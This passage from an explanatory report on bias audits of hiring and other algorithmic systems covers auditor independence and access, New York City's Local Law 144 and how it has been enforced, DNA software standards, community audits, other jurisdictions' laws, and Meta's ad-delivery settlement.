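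Most of the vendors whose systems auditors have examined are not on the list. Cognitec and pymetrics sell to police forces and employers, and the act gives researchers no right to their data, however many people their software affects. An outside auditor of the supermarket's hiring tool would still have to persuade the chain or the vendor to cooperate, or send in made-up applications.

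## Who audits, who pays and who sets the standard

The supermarket chain is most likely to cooperate with an auditor it has hired. That auditor would probably see more than a journalist could, but might need the chain's permission to publish anything.

### Access and freedom to publish

Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed 152 people involved in AI auditing, 56 of whom had worked on an audit. None of the auditors on a company's staff said they lacked the data or technical access they needed, compared with 58% of contractors and 50% of outsiders. Outsiders had more freedom to publish. Half of them always disclosed their results, while 30% of staff and contractors could do so half the time or less. These percentages are rough, because the survey included only 12 staff auditors, 16 contractors and 11 outsiders. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their work, seven provided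 some documentation and only four linked to results.

The table describes typical cases, which a particular contract or law can change.

| Auditor | Access | Independence | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy hired by the company | Data and staff, as far as the contract allows | Relies on the client for its fee and perhaps for future work | Often needs the client's permission |
| Regulator | May have legal power to demand data | Takes no fee, but may rely on the company's own tests | Depends on the law |
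| Journalist | Public records, scraped or donated data | No contract with the company | Free, but with legal risks |
| Academic | Outside tests, or data the company agrees to share | Depends on funding and data agreements | Usually free, unless the company has a veto |
| Campaign group | Outside tests and accounts from people affected | No contract, but often a position on the technology | Free, but with legal risks |

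Official bodies can also overlook bias, even though regulators have legal powers and no client. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) points out that the US standards agency NIST tested face recognition software for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. NIST began measuring these only after the Gender Shades study, and then found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times as likely as white men to be falsely identified. The US Food and Drug Administration has largely relied on companies' own tests of medical AI.

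Outsiders who publish freely still cannot control how companies use their work. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition searches, said its software was "100% accurate" across all demographic groups when tested with a method from the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group. Even if that was true, the claim did not address the legal complaints about how the company had obtained its photographs.

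Some companies prefer not to be audited. Several people told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that company lawyers discourage audits because evidence of bias could expose the company to legal claims. Paid auditors therefore tend to work for companies that expect a good result or are legally required to commission an audit.

### HireVue and its auditor

The screening company HireVue commissioned an audit from ORCAA, a consultancy run by Cathy O'Neil, and set the audit's scope. ORCAA reviewed HireVue's documents and interviewed people inside and outside the company, but the audit lacked details of the dataset. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results, according to Costanza-Chock and colleagues. HireVue also required anyone who wanted to check its public account against the full report to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

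The scope was also a problem. Raji and colleagues cite HireVue among companies that critics accused of drawing attention to fairness and away from matters that are harder to measure, such as privacy and whether the product works. A hiring test could select men and women at equal rates and still fail to identify good employees.

When the survey asked people to name the best auditors, ORCAA's founder, Cathy O'Neil, received the most mentions. The ORCAA case therefore suggests that a good reputation offers little protection if the client controls the report. A contract could let the auditor publish the full findings and correct any misleading account of them. The contractors who audited pymetrics published their methods and results.

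### Auditors in New York

New York City requires employers that use certain hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor. *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) draws on interviews, held in the second half of 2023, with 16 people who had experience of these audits. It found little agreement about what an auditor should do. Some interviewees calculated the figures and wrote the report. Others prepared a client's data beforehand, advised on reducing bias or certified that someone else had carried out the audit properly.

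The interviewees disagreed about whether auditors should give advice. Two thought that auditors should only assess a system, and refused to call themselves auditors because they also helped clients prepare. Another said that working closely with clients had improved their data and therefore the audit. Even so, an auditor who recommends a repair one year may be judging their own advice the next. The two who helped clients prepare also said this work paid better than the audit alone, and an auditor who hopes to sell such services has a reason not to upset the client. Two interviewees contrasted this with financial auditing, where US law forbids accountants from selling certain other services to companies whose accounts they audit. Some employers had even used another of their own departments as the independent auditor.

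Auditors had difficulty getting data even when a client was paying them, because the vendor often held the data and the law placed no duty on the vendor. One auditor described having to be "aggressive" with a vendor to get it. Some clients released little data at first but gave full access once early results suggested a problem.

The city's guidance said little about which records to include, and one interviewee admitted that a dishonest auditor could easily choose the ones that gave the best result. In the supermarket example, leaving out 100 of the rejected women would raise the women's selection rate from 20% to about 27%. The impact ratio would rise from 0.67 to 0.89, enough to pass the four-fifths rule. Another client had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were women. If an auditor then labelled applicants as men or women at random, the two groups would have almost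 the same selection rate however biased the tool was.

Job applicants had little influence on the audits. One interviewee did not think it was their job to meet both applicants' needs and the company's. Groves and colleagues could not interview every auditor they approached, and the large management consultancies were not yet doing these audits, so other auditors may have had different experiences. But the incentives the study describes would affect any auditor who relies on the audited company for work.

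### Lessons from other industries

Auditors in finance, environmental protection and health have dealt with these incentives for much longer. Raji and colleagues compared how such audits work in the United States. Nearly all the audits had specific standards, but they differed in who did them and who paid. Public agencies inspect nursing homes, for example, while private organisations check the safety of children's toys. When private firms do the work, the audited company usually pays them.

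Raji and colleagues cite audits of companies' environmental, social and governance performance as a warning for AI audits. These categories cover matters as different as global warming and executive pay, so an auditor can approve a company's report without establishing much about any of them. An audit of whether an AI system is "responsible" could be just as vague. Auditors of organic food, by contrast, check producers against a federal standard.

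Financial auditors also take fees from the companies they audit, under rules meant to limit the conflict of interest. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) lists possible safeguards for AI audits, including a ban on selling other services to the same client, legal liability for false assurance, and having the government select the auditor. The last could make a large difference. If a regulator chose the supermarket chain's auditor, the chain could still pay the fee, but it could not reward a lenient auditor with another contract.

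Someone also has to oversee the auditors. Groves and colleagues suggest a body like the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of listed companies, and an ombudsman to handle disputes. Respondents to the 2022 survey ranked accreditation of auditors among the least important of 13 possible regulatory measures, although 95% wanted mandatory audits. Accreditation could exclude incompetent firms, but if the law recognised only accredited auditors, it might also exclude newsrooms and community groups that have found serious problems. The public would then have to trust whoever granted the accreditation.

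### Audits against fixed criteria

Lam and colleagues, all affiliated with the auditing firm BABL AI, propose assurance audits modelled on financial auditing. An accredited auditor determines whether a system meets a published set of requirements. Each criterion must be clear enough for the auditor to verify from evidence whether the system meets it. At least some of the results become public.

With such an audit, different auditors should reach the same conclusion, a regulator can act on a clear failure, and a company cannot change the definition of success after seeing its results. The auditor may test the system directly or check tests that the company has run. Lam and colleagues base their procedure on the second approach, partly because it costs less at a large scale and partly because auditors then do not have to judge their own testing. They accept that direct testing may be a better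 safeguard against automatic approval. BABL AI has a commercial interest in such audits, but it has also carried them out in New York.

An audit with fixed criteria can leave the most important decision, what to predict, unexamined. Ragnedda and Ruiu use the term "bias laundering" for when a political choice about what to predict becomes a technical target and an audit then gives that choice authority. The algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting their costs could have met a demanding accuracy standard without anyone questioning whether cost was the right thing to predict.

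### Meeting a standard without meeting its aims

Even a standard with good aims can permit a weak audit, as *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* found for software that crime laboratories use to interpret DNA. The software calculates how strongly the DNA in a sample supports the claim that a suspect contributed to it. Each laboratory has to test the software before using it in real cases, and a US standard called ASB 018 sets requirements for these tests. The requirements concern reliability in general, not bias between groups, but a bias standard could also permit weak audits.

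The researchers examined five reports by four laboratories on the program STRmix and concluded that all five could count as compliant. Yet none of the reports established which kinds of sample the software could handle reliably, although getting laboratories to do this was one of the standard's main aims. Courts need this information, and some have excluded results because the sample fell outside the range a laboratory had established.

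Two of the laboratories gave the software the true number of contributors, which analysts do not know in real cases. In another laboratory's tests, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person samples. One report found false negative rates of up to 16% and said the software had performed "as expected", although the laboratory had never specified an acceptable rate.

The standard's wording allowed all this. It requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and to "consider" the effect of a wrong estimate of the number of contributors, which they can do with very little testing. It also requires "sufficient" studies without specifying how many or requiring laboratories to justify their choice. To check whether repeated runs gave similar answers, one laboratory used a single sample and another used eight.

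The researchers read each requirement as leniently as possible, so an official assessor might have rejected some of the reports. Only one report claims to comply with ASB 018, and three are older than the standard. The five reports also come from a voluntary public collection, while about 90 US laboratories use STRmix. The study is therefore better evidence of what the standard permits than of what laboratories usually do. The standard's permissiveness is still a serious weakness, because a US court has already counted compliance with such standards in favour of admitting results from DNA software.

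ASB 018 would not meet Lam and colleagues' own requirement for clear, verifiable criteria, so its failings are not a reason to reject assurance audits altogether. But they do show that a bias standard would need to make a company state in advance which groups it will compare, how large a gap is unacceptable, how many people it will test and what it will do if the system fails. An exact formula is not enough, since the New York auditors had one and could still choose which records to put into it.

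### The European standard on bias

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard on managing bias to support the EU's AI Act. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, the law presumes that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. Providers of hiring tools will generally assess their own compliance, so there may be no outside auditor to challenge a lenient reading of the standard.

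If the standard only asked providers to "consider" differences between groups, a vendor might satisfy it by pooling applicants for hundreds of jobs. Pooling of this kind concealed adverse impact in the pymetrics records. A requirement to report each job separately would be much harder to evade.

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* recommends that the drafting of a standard include people outside the organisations that will use it, because those organisations tend to want flexibility. Defence lawyers could help draft a standard for DNA software, and trade unions and applicants rejected by hiring tools could help draft one for those tools.

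### Audits by the public and affected communities

Some researchers want members of the public to carry out audits as well as help write the rules. In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) recruited 110 people online to evaluate descriptions of 13 public-sector systems, such as a tool that ranks applicants for public housing. Each person judged up to three systems, identifying whom each system might harm and what its designers might have overlooked. Participants also rated the risk of a mistake on a five-point scale, giving an average of 4.33 to a system that detects immigration fraud and 3.20 to one that optimises renewable energy production.

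These ratings broadly agreed with the researchers' view of how severe the harm could be, which suggests that people without training can tell serious risks from minor ones. The agreement does not show that they found anything experts had missed. The participants had also read sample answers from a fictional social worker, which may have influenced their own. The groups they expected a system to harm did not always match the ones they wanted its designers to prioritise.

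*All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific example of what users can notice in search results. In three workshops, 21 people, many of them students, tried a search system built for the study. When they searched Wikipedia for "famous doctor", the more advanced of the system's two ranking methods got a perfect score on a standard measure of relevance. But participants asked whether all the doctors were dead and male, and noticed that most were European. The relevance score could not have revealed this, but an expert counting the people in the results would have found it.

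The same participants accepted a deliberately manipulated ranking until the workshop leaders had repeatedly prompted them to look more closely. The researchers had added words to one person's Wikipedia entry to move it from 17th place into the top five results for "Tylenol", a painkiller brand. Rezk and colleagues think the method's earlier good results had made people less critical. An expert who compared the rankings before and after the change would have found the manipulation easily.

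For *Queering the Audits* (2026), Pranav, Valentine and colleagues held a 90-minute workshop with 16 queer people at an AI conference. Four groups each discussed a hypothetical system and recorded possible harms on a worksheet. The group that considered a therapy chatbot for queer youth worried that its training transcripts would include therapists' prejudices, but recognised that it might be worth the risk for someone with no safe access to a sympathetic therapist. Another group considered the workers who label hateful content to train moderation systems. They pointed out that a queer worker in a hostile country might be unable to tell anyone why the work was distressing, a problem few auditors would think of if they measured only the finished system's error rates.

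The participants had technical backgrounds in AI, and the researchers did not compare the workshop with an expert audit. They acknowledge that they cannot show the workshop found harms that a technical audit would miss. There is better evidence from ordinary use of Twitter, where users noticed apparent bias in how the platform cropped photographs. In 2021 the company released the code and offered cash prizes for finding further harms.

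### Cost, representativeness and unpaid work

Community audits take time, and companies may ignore the results. One internal auditor told Costanza-Chock and colleagues about design workshops that produced plenty of sticky notes but never a change to a model or its data. In the same survey, 41% of auditors called it critical to involve the people most at risk, but only two provided documents showing they had done so.

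Payments to participants can be small. Rezk and colleagues paid participants £40 each, or £840 in total, though planning the workshops and analysing the discussions must have cost far more. Such workshops are probably most useful at the start of an audit, when the auditor is deciding which groups and harms to examine, because even precise measurements are of little use if the auditor chooses the wrong ones.

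Representativeness is a more difficult problem. Pranav and colleagues accept that sixteen people at a conference cannot speak for queer people in general. The participants don't need to be representative to suggest possible harms, which an auditor can then measure in a larger sample, but they may miss harms that affect only people who were not invited. Participants can also disagree, as members of the public did when they ranked the biases of AI agents. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study with educators in Hawaii, recommends that community auditors record their reasons and see how others judged the same case, rather than have their disagreements treated as errors.

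*Whose Knowledge Counts?* warns of the risk that the people whom AI systems harm most will have to do most of the work of proving the harm. It recommends designing tasks for different levels of involvement, because community auditors differ in experience. Paying participants would address the unequal work more directly, but a vendor that pays them may invite only people who like its product, and may keep their criticisms private. A regulator or an independent fund could choose and pay the participants instead, and let them publish what they find.

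## Bias audits required by law

A company that expects a bad result has little reason to commission a bias audit, so a few governments have made some audits compulsory. New York City was the first to require them for commercial software, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the first months of the city's Local Law 144. The city passed the law in 2021 and, after two delays, began enforcing it in July 2023. It bars employers and employment agencies from using certain hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has assessed them for bias within the past year.

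### Which tools count

The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or AI and "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in choosing people. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

The supermarket chain passes only high scorers to a recruiter, so it relies on the score alone and needs an audit. If it instead showed recruiters every application with its score and told them to weigh the score and work experience equally, the same software would fall outside the law. A woman who applied to two chains that used the same tool might find an audit at one and none at the other, and she would have no way of knowing why.

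New York City's law has several other limits. Screening counts as an employment decision, but searching a résumé bank or inviting people to apply does not, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The law covers a job, including a remote one, only if it belongs to an office in the city. The audit has to cover only sex and race or ethnicity, so an employer can comply without checking how its tool treats older or disabled applicants. Industry lobbying helped shape both the definition of a covered tool and this short list of groups, according to earlier research that Gerchick and colleagues cite.

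### What the audit contains

The employer must ensure that an audit takes place, although a vendor may arrange one for its own product. The auditor must not be employed by either company, have a significant financial interest in either, or have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. The city does not approve auditors. An outside firm can count as independent even though the employer or vendor hires and pays it.

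For a tool that accepts or rejects people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The employer must publish these on its website, along with the number of people in each group, the number whose group is unknown, the source of the data, the date of the audit and the date it began using the tool.

Local Law 144 sets no passing threshold, so an employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without violating it. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but a different agency, the city's Commission on Human Rights, handles those claims. *Null Compliance* describes the law as designed to rely on publicity. Applicants could avoid employers with bad results, so employers and vendors would want fairer tools.

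The rules on data are loose. Auditors are meant to use records of real decisions, and may pool records from several employers and different types of job. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed some of its own records or is using the tool for the first time. The guide sets no minimum contribution. The pymetrics study found that such pooling can hide adverse impact in individual jobs.

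If the records are insufficient, the auditor may use "test data", for which the department has set no requirements. Auditors are not allowed to estimate anyone's race or sex. An employer that never asks applicants for this information could therefore qualify to use test data even if it has data on thousands of real decisions.

Auditors can also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is sensible in an audit of 500 applicants, where such a group would have fewer than ten members. But in a pooled audit of 100,000 applicants, it could exclude a group of 1,900 people, which is easily enough for a useful estimate. A minimum number of people would have been a better rule than a minimum share.

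### The above-median measure

Some tools give applicants a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor reports each group's scoring rate, which is the share of its members who score above the sample's median. The auditor then uses these rates in place of selection rates to calculate the impact ratios.

The flaw is that few employers advance exactly half of their applicants. Suppose that equal numbers of men and women apply, that both groups' scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, and that the men's average is a fifth of a standard deviation higher. The table shows what happens at different cut-offs.

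| Applicants the employer advances | Men who advance | Women who advance | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 95% | 96.0% | 94.0% | 0.98 |
| Top 50% (the published measure) | 54.0% | 46.0% | 0.85 |
| Top 10% | 11.7% | 8.3% | 0.70 |
| Top 5% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 0.66 |
| Top 1% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.59 |

The published ratio of 0.85 passes the four-fifths rule, but an employer that advances one applicant in ten would fail it. Small differences in average scores matter more at the top of the range, where popular employers set their cut-offs. The measure can also make a tool look worse than it is in use if the employer rejects only the lowest scorers. Gerchick and colleagues recommend reporting the gap at every score, which would let readers find the figure for an employer's actual cut-off.

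### Notice and penalties

At least ten business days before using such a tool, employers must tell applicants who live in the city that they will use it and which qualifications or characteristics it assesses. They can put this in the job advertisement, send it by post or email, or publish it on their website without naming a particular job.

The notice must explain how to request a reasonable accommodation under other laws, for example because of a disability. Employers need not offer a human alternative unless another law requires one, so most applicants can be sure of avoiding the tool only by not applying. Some summaries nevertheless describe the notice requirement as a right to opt out.

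Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. At the higher rate, one violation that lasted all year would cost $547,500. The law does not specify whether an employer commits one violation per tool, per job posting or per applicant, so the maximum total penalty is unclear.

### The search for 391 employers' audits

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

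According to the study, the lack of a visible report from about 95% of employers does not show that they were all breaking the law, because an outsider cannot tell why a report is missing. An employer might not use a covered tool, or may have decided that its recruiters give the score too little weight for the law to apply. It may have emailed its notices or posted its report on an obscure page. Less innocently, it may never have heard of the law, or may have commissioned an audit and kept the result private to avoid a lawsuit.

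The researchers found 18 bias audit reports among 391 employers. They use the term "null compliance" to mean that nobody outside a company can tell whether it has complied. If only 20 of the employers used tools covered by the law, the 18 reports would mean 90% compliance, but if 300 did, compliance would be 6%.

The results that employers did publish were mostly favourable. According to Gerchick and colleagues, the students found 13 different reports with 386 impact ratios, 96% of which were above 0.8. This is weak evidence that the tools are fair, because employers with poor results have good reason not to publish them. A published ratio of 0.6 could help an applicant bring a discrimination claim, which could cost the employer far more than the city's fines.

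### What 116 audits reported

Gerchick and colleagues made a longer search, from July 2023 to November 2024, and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of position as one audit. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. The search took six researchers hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection. Some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. One report disappeared from its website before the researchers had saved a copy.

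Of the 116 audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Each audit contains several sets of results, such as breakdowns by race and by sex, and 23% of these sets included a ratio below 0.8. The first figure is higher because a single low ratio in any set counts the whole audit.

The same effect largely explains why 53% of audits could have at least one low ratio even though 96% of the ratios in the students' smaller collection were above 0.8. An audit can contain more than 20 ratios, and if each of 20 ratios had an independent 4% chance of being low, about 56% of audits would contain at least one. Some of these low ratios will be due to chance in small groups and others may be signs of serious bias, but counting the audits with low ratios doesn't show which are which.

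All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none came from comparing all women with all men. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had a rate less than four-fifths that of a group of white applicants. The other sets showed no clear pattern.

About 16% of the reports used test data, and at least one auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function in Python. Such a function gives every invented applicant the same chance of any score, so the results provide no information about how the tool treats real job seekers. With a thousand applicants in each of two groups, the lower group's impact ratio on the above-median measure would be above about 0.92 roughly 95% of the time, however biased the real tool was. Another set of test data gave every group the same selection rate. While the city was drafting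 its rules, *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, from the US research institute Data & Society, described the law as making employers account for how their systems treat "the actual population of job seekers".

Real records had their own problems, mainly because of pooling across employers. Readers usually could not tell how many of the decisions in a report came from the employer that published it. Gerchick and colleagues also found what they call silent duplicates, which are reports from different employers that contain many identical figures. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on HireVue tools seemed likely to include results from the same analyses. All the duplicates were in audits by one firm, DCI Consulting Group. The city's rules allow pooling, so duplicates need not be improper, but a reader of four such reports might think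 that four employers had each tested their own hiring.

Auditors also calculated impact ratios differently. An impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, so it should never exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained one that did. The auditors had used a group other than the most selected one as the reference, often because they interpreted the rules on which groups to include differently. The choice of reference group can change an audit's conclusion. Suppose a small group has a selection rate of 60%, a second group 50% and a third 45%. The third group's impact ratio is 0.75 if the small group is the reference and 0.90 if the second group is.

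Many reports lacked basic details. The researchers could not find the job or position in 62% of the audits, or the date when the employer began using the tool in 86%, although the law requires that date. Missing demographic data also made the ratios uncertain. Some companies still drew confident conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". One auditor passed tools on various standards even when demographic data were missing for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

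Several of these faults would be easy to fix. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file each audit with the enforcing agency before using the tool, in a standard, machine-readable format. The agency would publish the audits and keep the old ones. People would no longer have to search for audits, and duplicates would be obvious, but the agency would still need to check whether employers that filed nothing were using covered tools.

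### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations. According to the guide, complaints should include the name and type of the tool, but an applicant whose employer never sent a notice will rarely know that a tool was used.

In June 2025, the commissioner of the enforcing department told the city council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She also said that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the administration that passed the law had provided no new resources to address this gap.

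In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department received only two complaints about these tools in that period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026). The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling the city's public hotline. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that 75% of the test calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

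The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data, and how companies had published the results. Because these violations were unconfirmed and one company may account for several, the count does not show how many companies broke the law. The sample also included only companies that had published audits, so it provides no information about those that had not.

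DLA Piper reports that in these cases the department neither followed its written procedures for such reviews nor consulted the city's technology office, as it could have. Timko and Schmidt add that the Comptroller thought the department could look for violations without waiting for a complaint. *Null Compliance* had instead interpreted the law as giving the department no power to investigate proactively.

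The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, use technical experts and monitor whether employers renewed their audits each year. But it denied there was evidence of widespread violations. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Those refusals matter more than the promises, because better handling of complaints will achieve little if hardly anyone complains. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, the firm whose audits contained the silent duplicates, and DCI gains business if enforcement becomes stricter, but their account of the figures agrees with DLA Piper's.

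### New York in 2026

Samuel Levine, who had led consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner at the start of 2026. The city also gave the department more money. In May it had 409 staff and authority to employ 561, the most in its history, according to the *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026). Levine told the council about cases against more than a dozen named businesses, involving issues such as delivery workers' pay and hidden fees, but did not mention Local Law 144.

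By autumn, Levine was stressing the use of existing laws against AI companies, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. In November, the law firm WilmerHale warned clients in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect more aggressive enforcement, and advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. The department had also acquired a research and analytics division, which could help it check audits without waiting for complaints.

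New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. In May, a council member introduced *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026), a bill to create an AI oversight office within the department. The office would run an online complaint portal and recommend enforcement, but could not impose penalties. Neither measure would set a passing threshold for bias audits.

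### What other laws require

Lawmakers elsewhere have generally preferred company self-assessments, or a plain ban on discrimination, to outside bias audits. The table compares New York City's law with five others.

| Law | What it requires | Who sees the result | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yearly bias audit by an independent auditor | The public sees a summary | Nothing under this law, whatever the ratios |
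| EU AI Act, for hiring tools | Assessment by the provider, including checks for bias | Mainly authorities, on request | Correction, withdrawal or fines if the provider breaks its duties |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yearly independent audit of very large platforms' compliance | Regulators, and the public in edited form | The platform must respond to recommendations and may face fines |
| Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024 | Yearly impact assessment by the deployer | The state attorney general, on request | Possible action by the attorney general |
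| Illinois Human Rights Act | Notice and non-discrimination | Nobody, unless there is a complaint | A discrimination claim |
| California's employment rules | Non-discrimination and record-keeping | Nobody, unless there is a complaint | A discrimination claim, in which testing can count as evidence |

The EU AI Act treats hiring tools as high-risk. Their providers must examine training and test data for bias, document how the system works and assess whether it meets the act's requirements. They must give authorities the documentation on request, and their instructions to employers must, where appropriate, describe how the system performs for particular groups. A public database will list the systems, but providers need not publish selection rates. Certain deployers, chiefly public bodies, must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights, though a private supermarket chain usually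 would not have to do this for its hiring tool.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 but have been postponed to December 2027. Until then, the AI Act's requirements for these tools do not apply, but older discrimination and data protection laws still protect applicants in the EU.

The Digital Services Act requires an outside audit, at the platform's expense. The auditor checks whether the platform has met its duties under the act, which include assessing risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. If the auditor recommends changes, the platform has a month to adopt them or explain why it will not. This follow-up is stronger than New York's, where an employer can publish a bad result without comment. But the audit covers much more than bias, and a platform can receive a favourable opinion without publishing any comparison between groups. Platforms can also remove confidential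 information from the public version.

Colorado's 2024 act was broader than New York's law. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Deployers had to assess their systems every year and tell the attorney general if they discovered discrimination. Those reports would have given a public authority the kind of result that New York employers can keep private. But deployers could do the assessments themselves, because the act did not require an independent auditor. In 2025 the legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026, and later revisions may have removed some of these duties.

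Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, whether or not they intended it. They may not use postcodes as a stand-in for such groups, and must tell people when they use AI in employment decisions. The law does not require an audit. An older Illinois law requires something closer to one, but it covers very few employers. If an employer relies entirely on AI analysis of video interviews to decide whom to meet in person, it must report the race and ethnicity of the people it did and did not invite. A state department then analyses the figures for signs of racial bias.

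California's rules, in force since October 2025, apply existing discrimination law to automated hiring systems and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. Employers don't have to test for bias, but if an applicant sues, the court can consider whether the employer did so, how well and what it did about the results. That gives employers a reason to commission a serious audit, since a weak one may not help their defence, and to keep the results private until they need them. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) described employers' obligations in the state as increasingly complex by July.

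Illinois and California forbid discriminatory results but do not require most employers to measure them. New York City's audit law requires this measurement, and other laws determine whether the results are illegal. An employer with jobs in all three places could comply with the New York City law through an audit that pools several jobs and still lose a discrimination case in Illinois over one of those jobs.

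### The federal retreat

New York's approach depends on someone using other laws to act on bad audit results, and the federal government has become much less likely to do so. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against adverse impact. The EEOC then told its staff to close complaints based only on adverse impact by the end of September 2025. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion against the EEOC's guidelines went further by challenging the legal basis for such cases.

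An executive order cannot repeal the federal statute that lets workers sue over adverse impact, and state and city laws are separate from federal law. But private plaintiffs have to find the evidence and pay for the case themselves. If the supermarket chain published an impact ratio of 0.67, a rejected applicant in New York could still complain to the city's Commission on Human Rights or go to court, but she could expect little help from the EEOC.

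The administration has also opposed state AI laws directly. In an executive order of December 2025, it criticised Colorado's act by name, told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for proposals for a federal law that would override state laws in conflict with its policy. Goldberg Segalla's *As Artificial Intelligence Becomes More Self Regulated on Federal Level*, a law firm's advice to employers, notes that the order is not legislation and that no such federal law existed when the firm wrote. Employers still have to follow state and city laws unless a federal law overrides them or a court rules against a particular one.

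## What happens after an audit finds bias

If the supermarket chain published its impact ratio of 0.67, New York City's audit law would still let it use the tool. Any change would have to come from the chain or someone with other powers, such as a court, equality body or data protection regulator. These routes differ a good deal in what they can achieve and whether anyone checks the result.

### Meta's settlement over housing advertisements

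In June 2022, Meta, Facebook's owner, settled a lawsuit in which the US Justice Department accused it of discriminating in housing advertisements. According to the Justice Department, the case grew out of a complaint by the Department of Housing and Urban Development. Journalists and academics had already found that Facebook delivered some advertisements unevenly by race and sex. Reuters (2022) reported that Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the law allowed.

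The settlement mainly required Meta to change its delivery system. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, Meta stopped using a tool that showed housing advertisements to people who resembled other users. It also built a Variance Reduction System, which is meant to make the people who see a housing advertisement resemble those who could have seen it.

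For each housing advertisement, Meta starts with everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has recently seen any advertisement on its platforms. It calculates each group's share of these people's views of all advertisements in the past 30 days, then compares this with the group's share of views of the housing advertisement. The "variance" is half the sum of the absolute differences, as in the comparison of generated images with census figures. If women account for 50% of all advertisement views but 40% of the housing advertisement's views, the variance is 10%.

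In January 2023, the two sides agreed what proportion of advertisements had to stay within a 10% variance and what proportion within 5%. The table compares these targets with the results for May to August 2024 in *Meta VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) by Guidehouse, the consultancy that reviewed Meta's compliance.

| Variance limit | Target, 300 or more appearances | Result | Target, over 1,000 appearances | Result |
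|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target. It had proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid for its work, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied and got the same percentages. It also tested Meta's method on invented data and found that the results were sensitive to how confident Meta had to be before assigning someone a race from their surname and postcode. But Guidehouse ran no advertisements itself and received no information on costs, so it could not independently confirm who had seen which advertisements.

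Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran their own advertisements for *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They also criticise Meta's targets for counting how often an advertisement appears instead of how many people see it. Suppose 600 men and 400 women each see a housing advertisement once, and the eligible audience is half women. Meta could bring the variance, the gap between the actual and eligible audiences, to zero by showing the advertisement again to 200 of the same women, although no additional woman would learn about the home. It could also stop showing it to 200 of the men, which would close the gap without helping any women.

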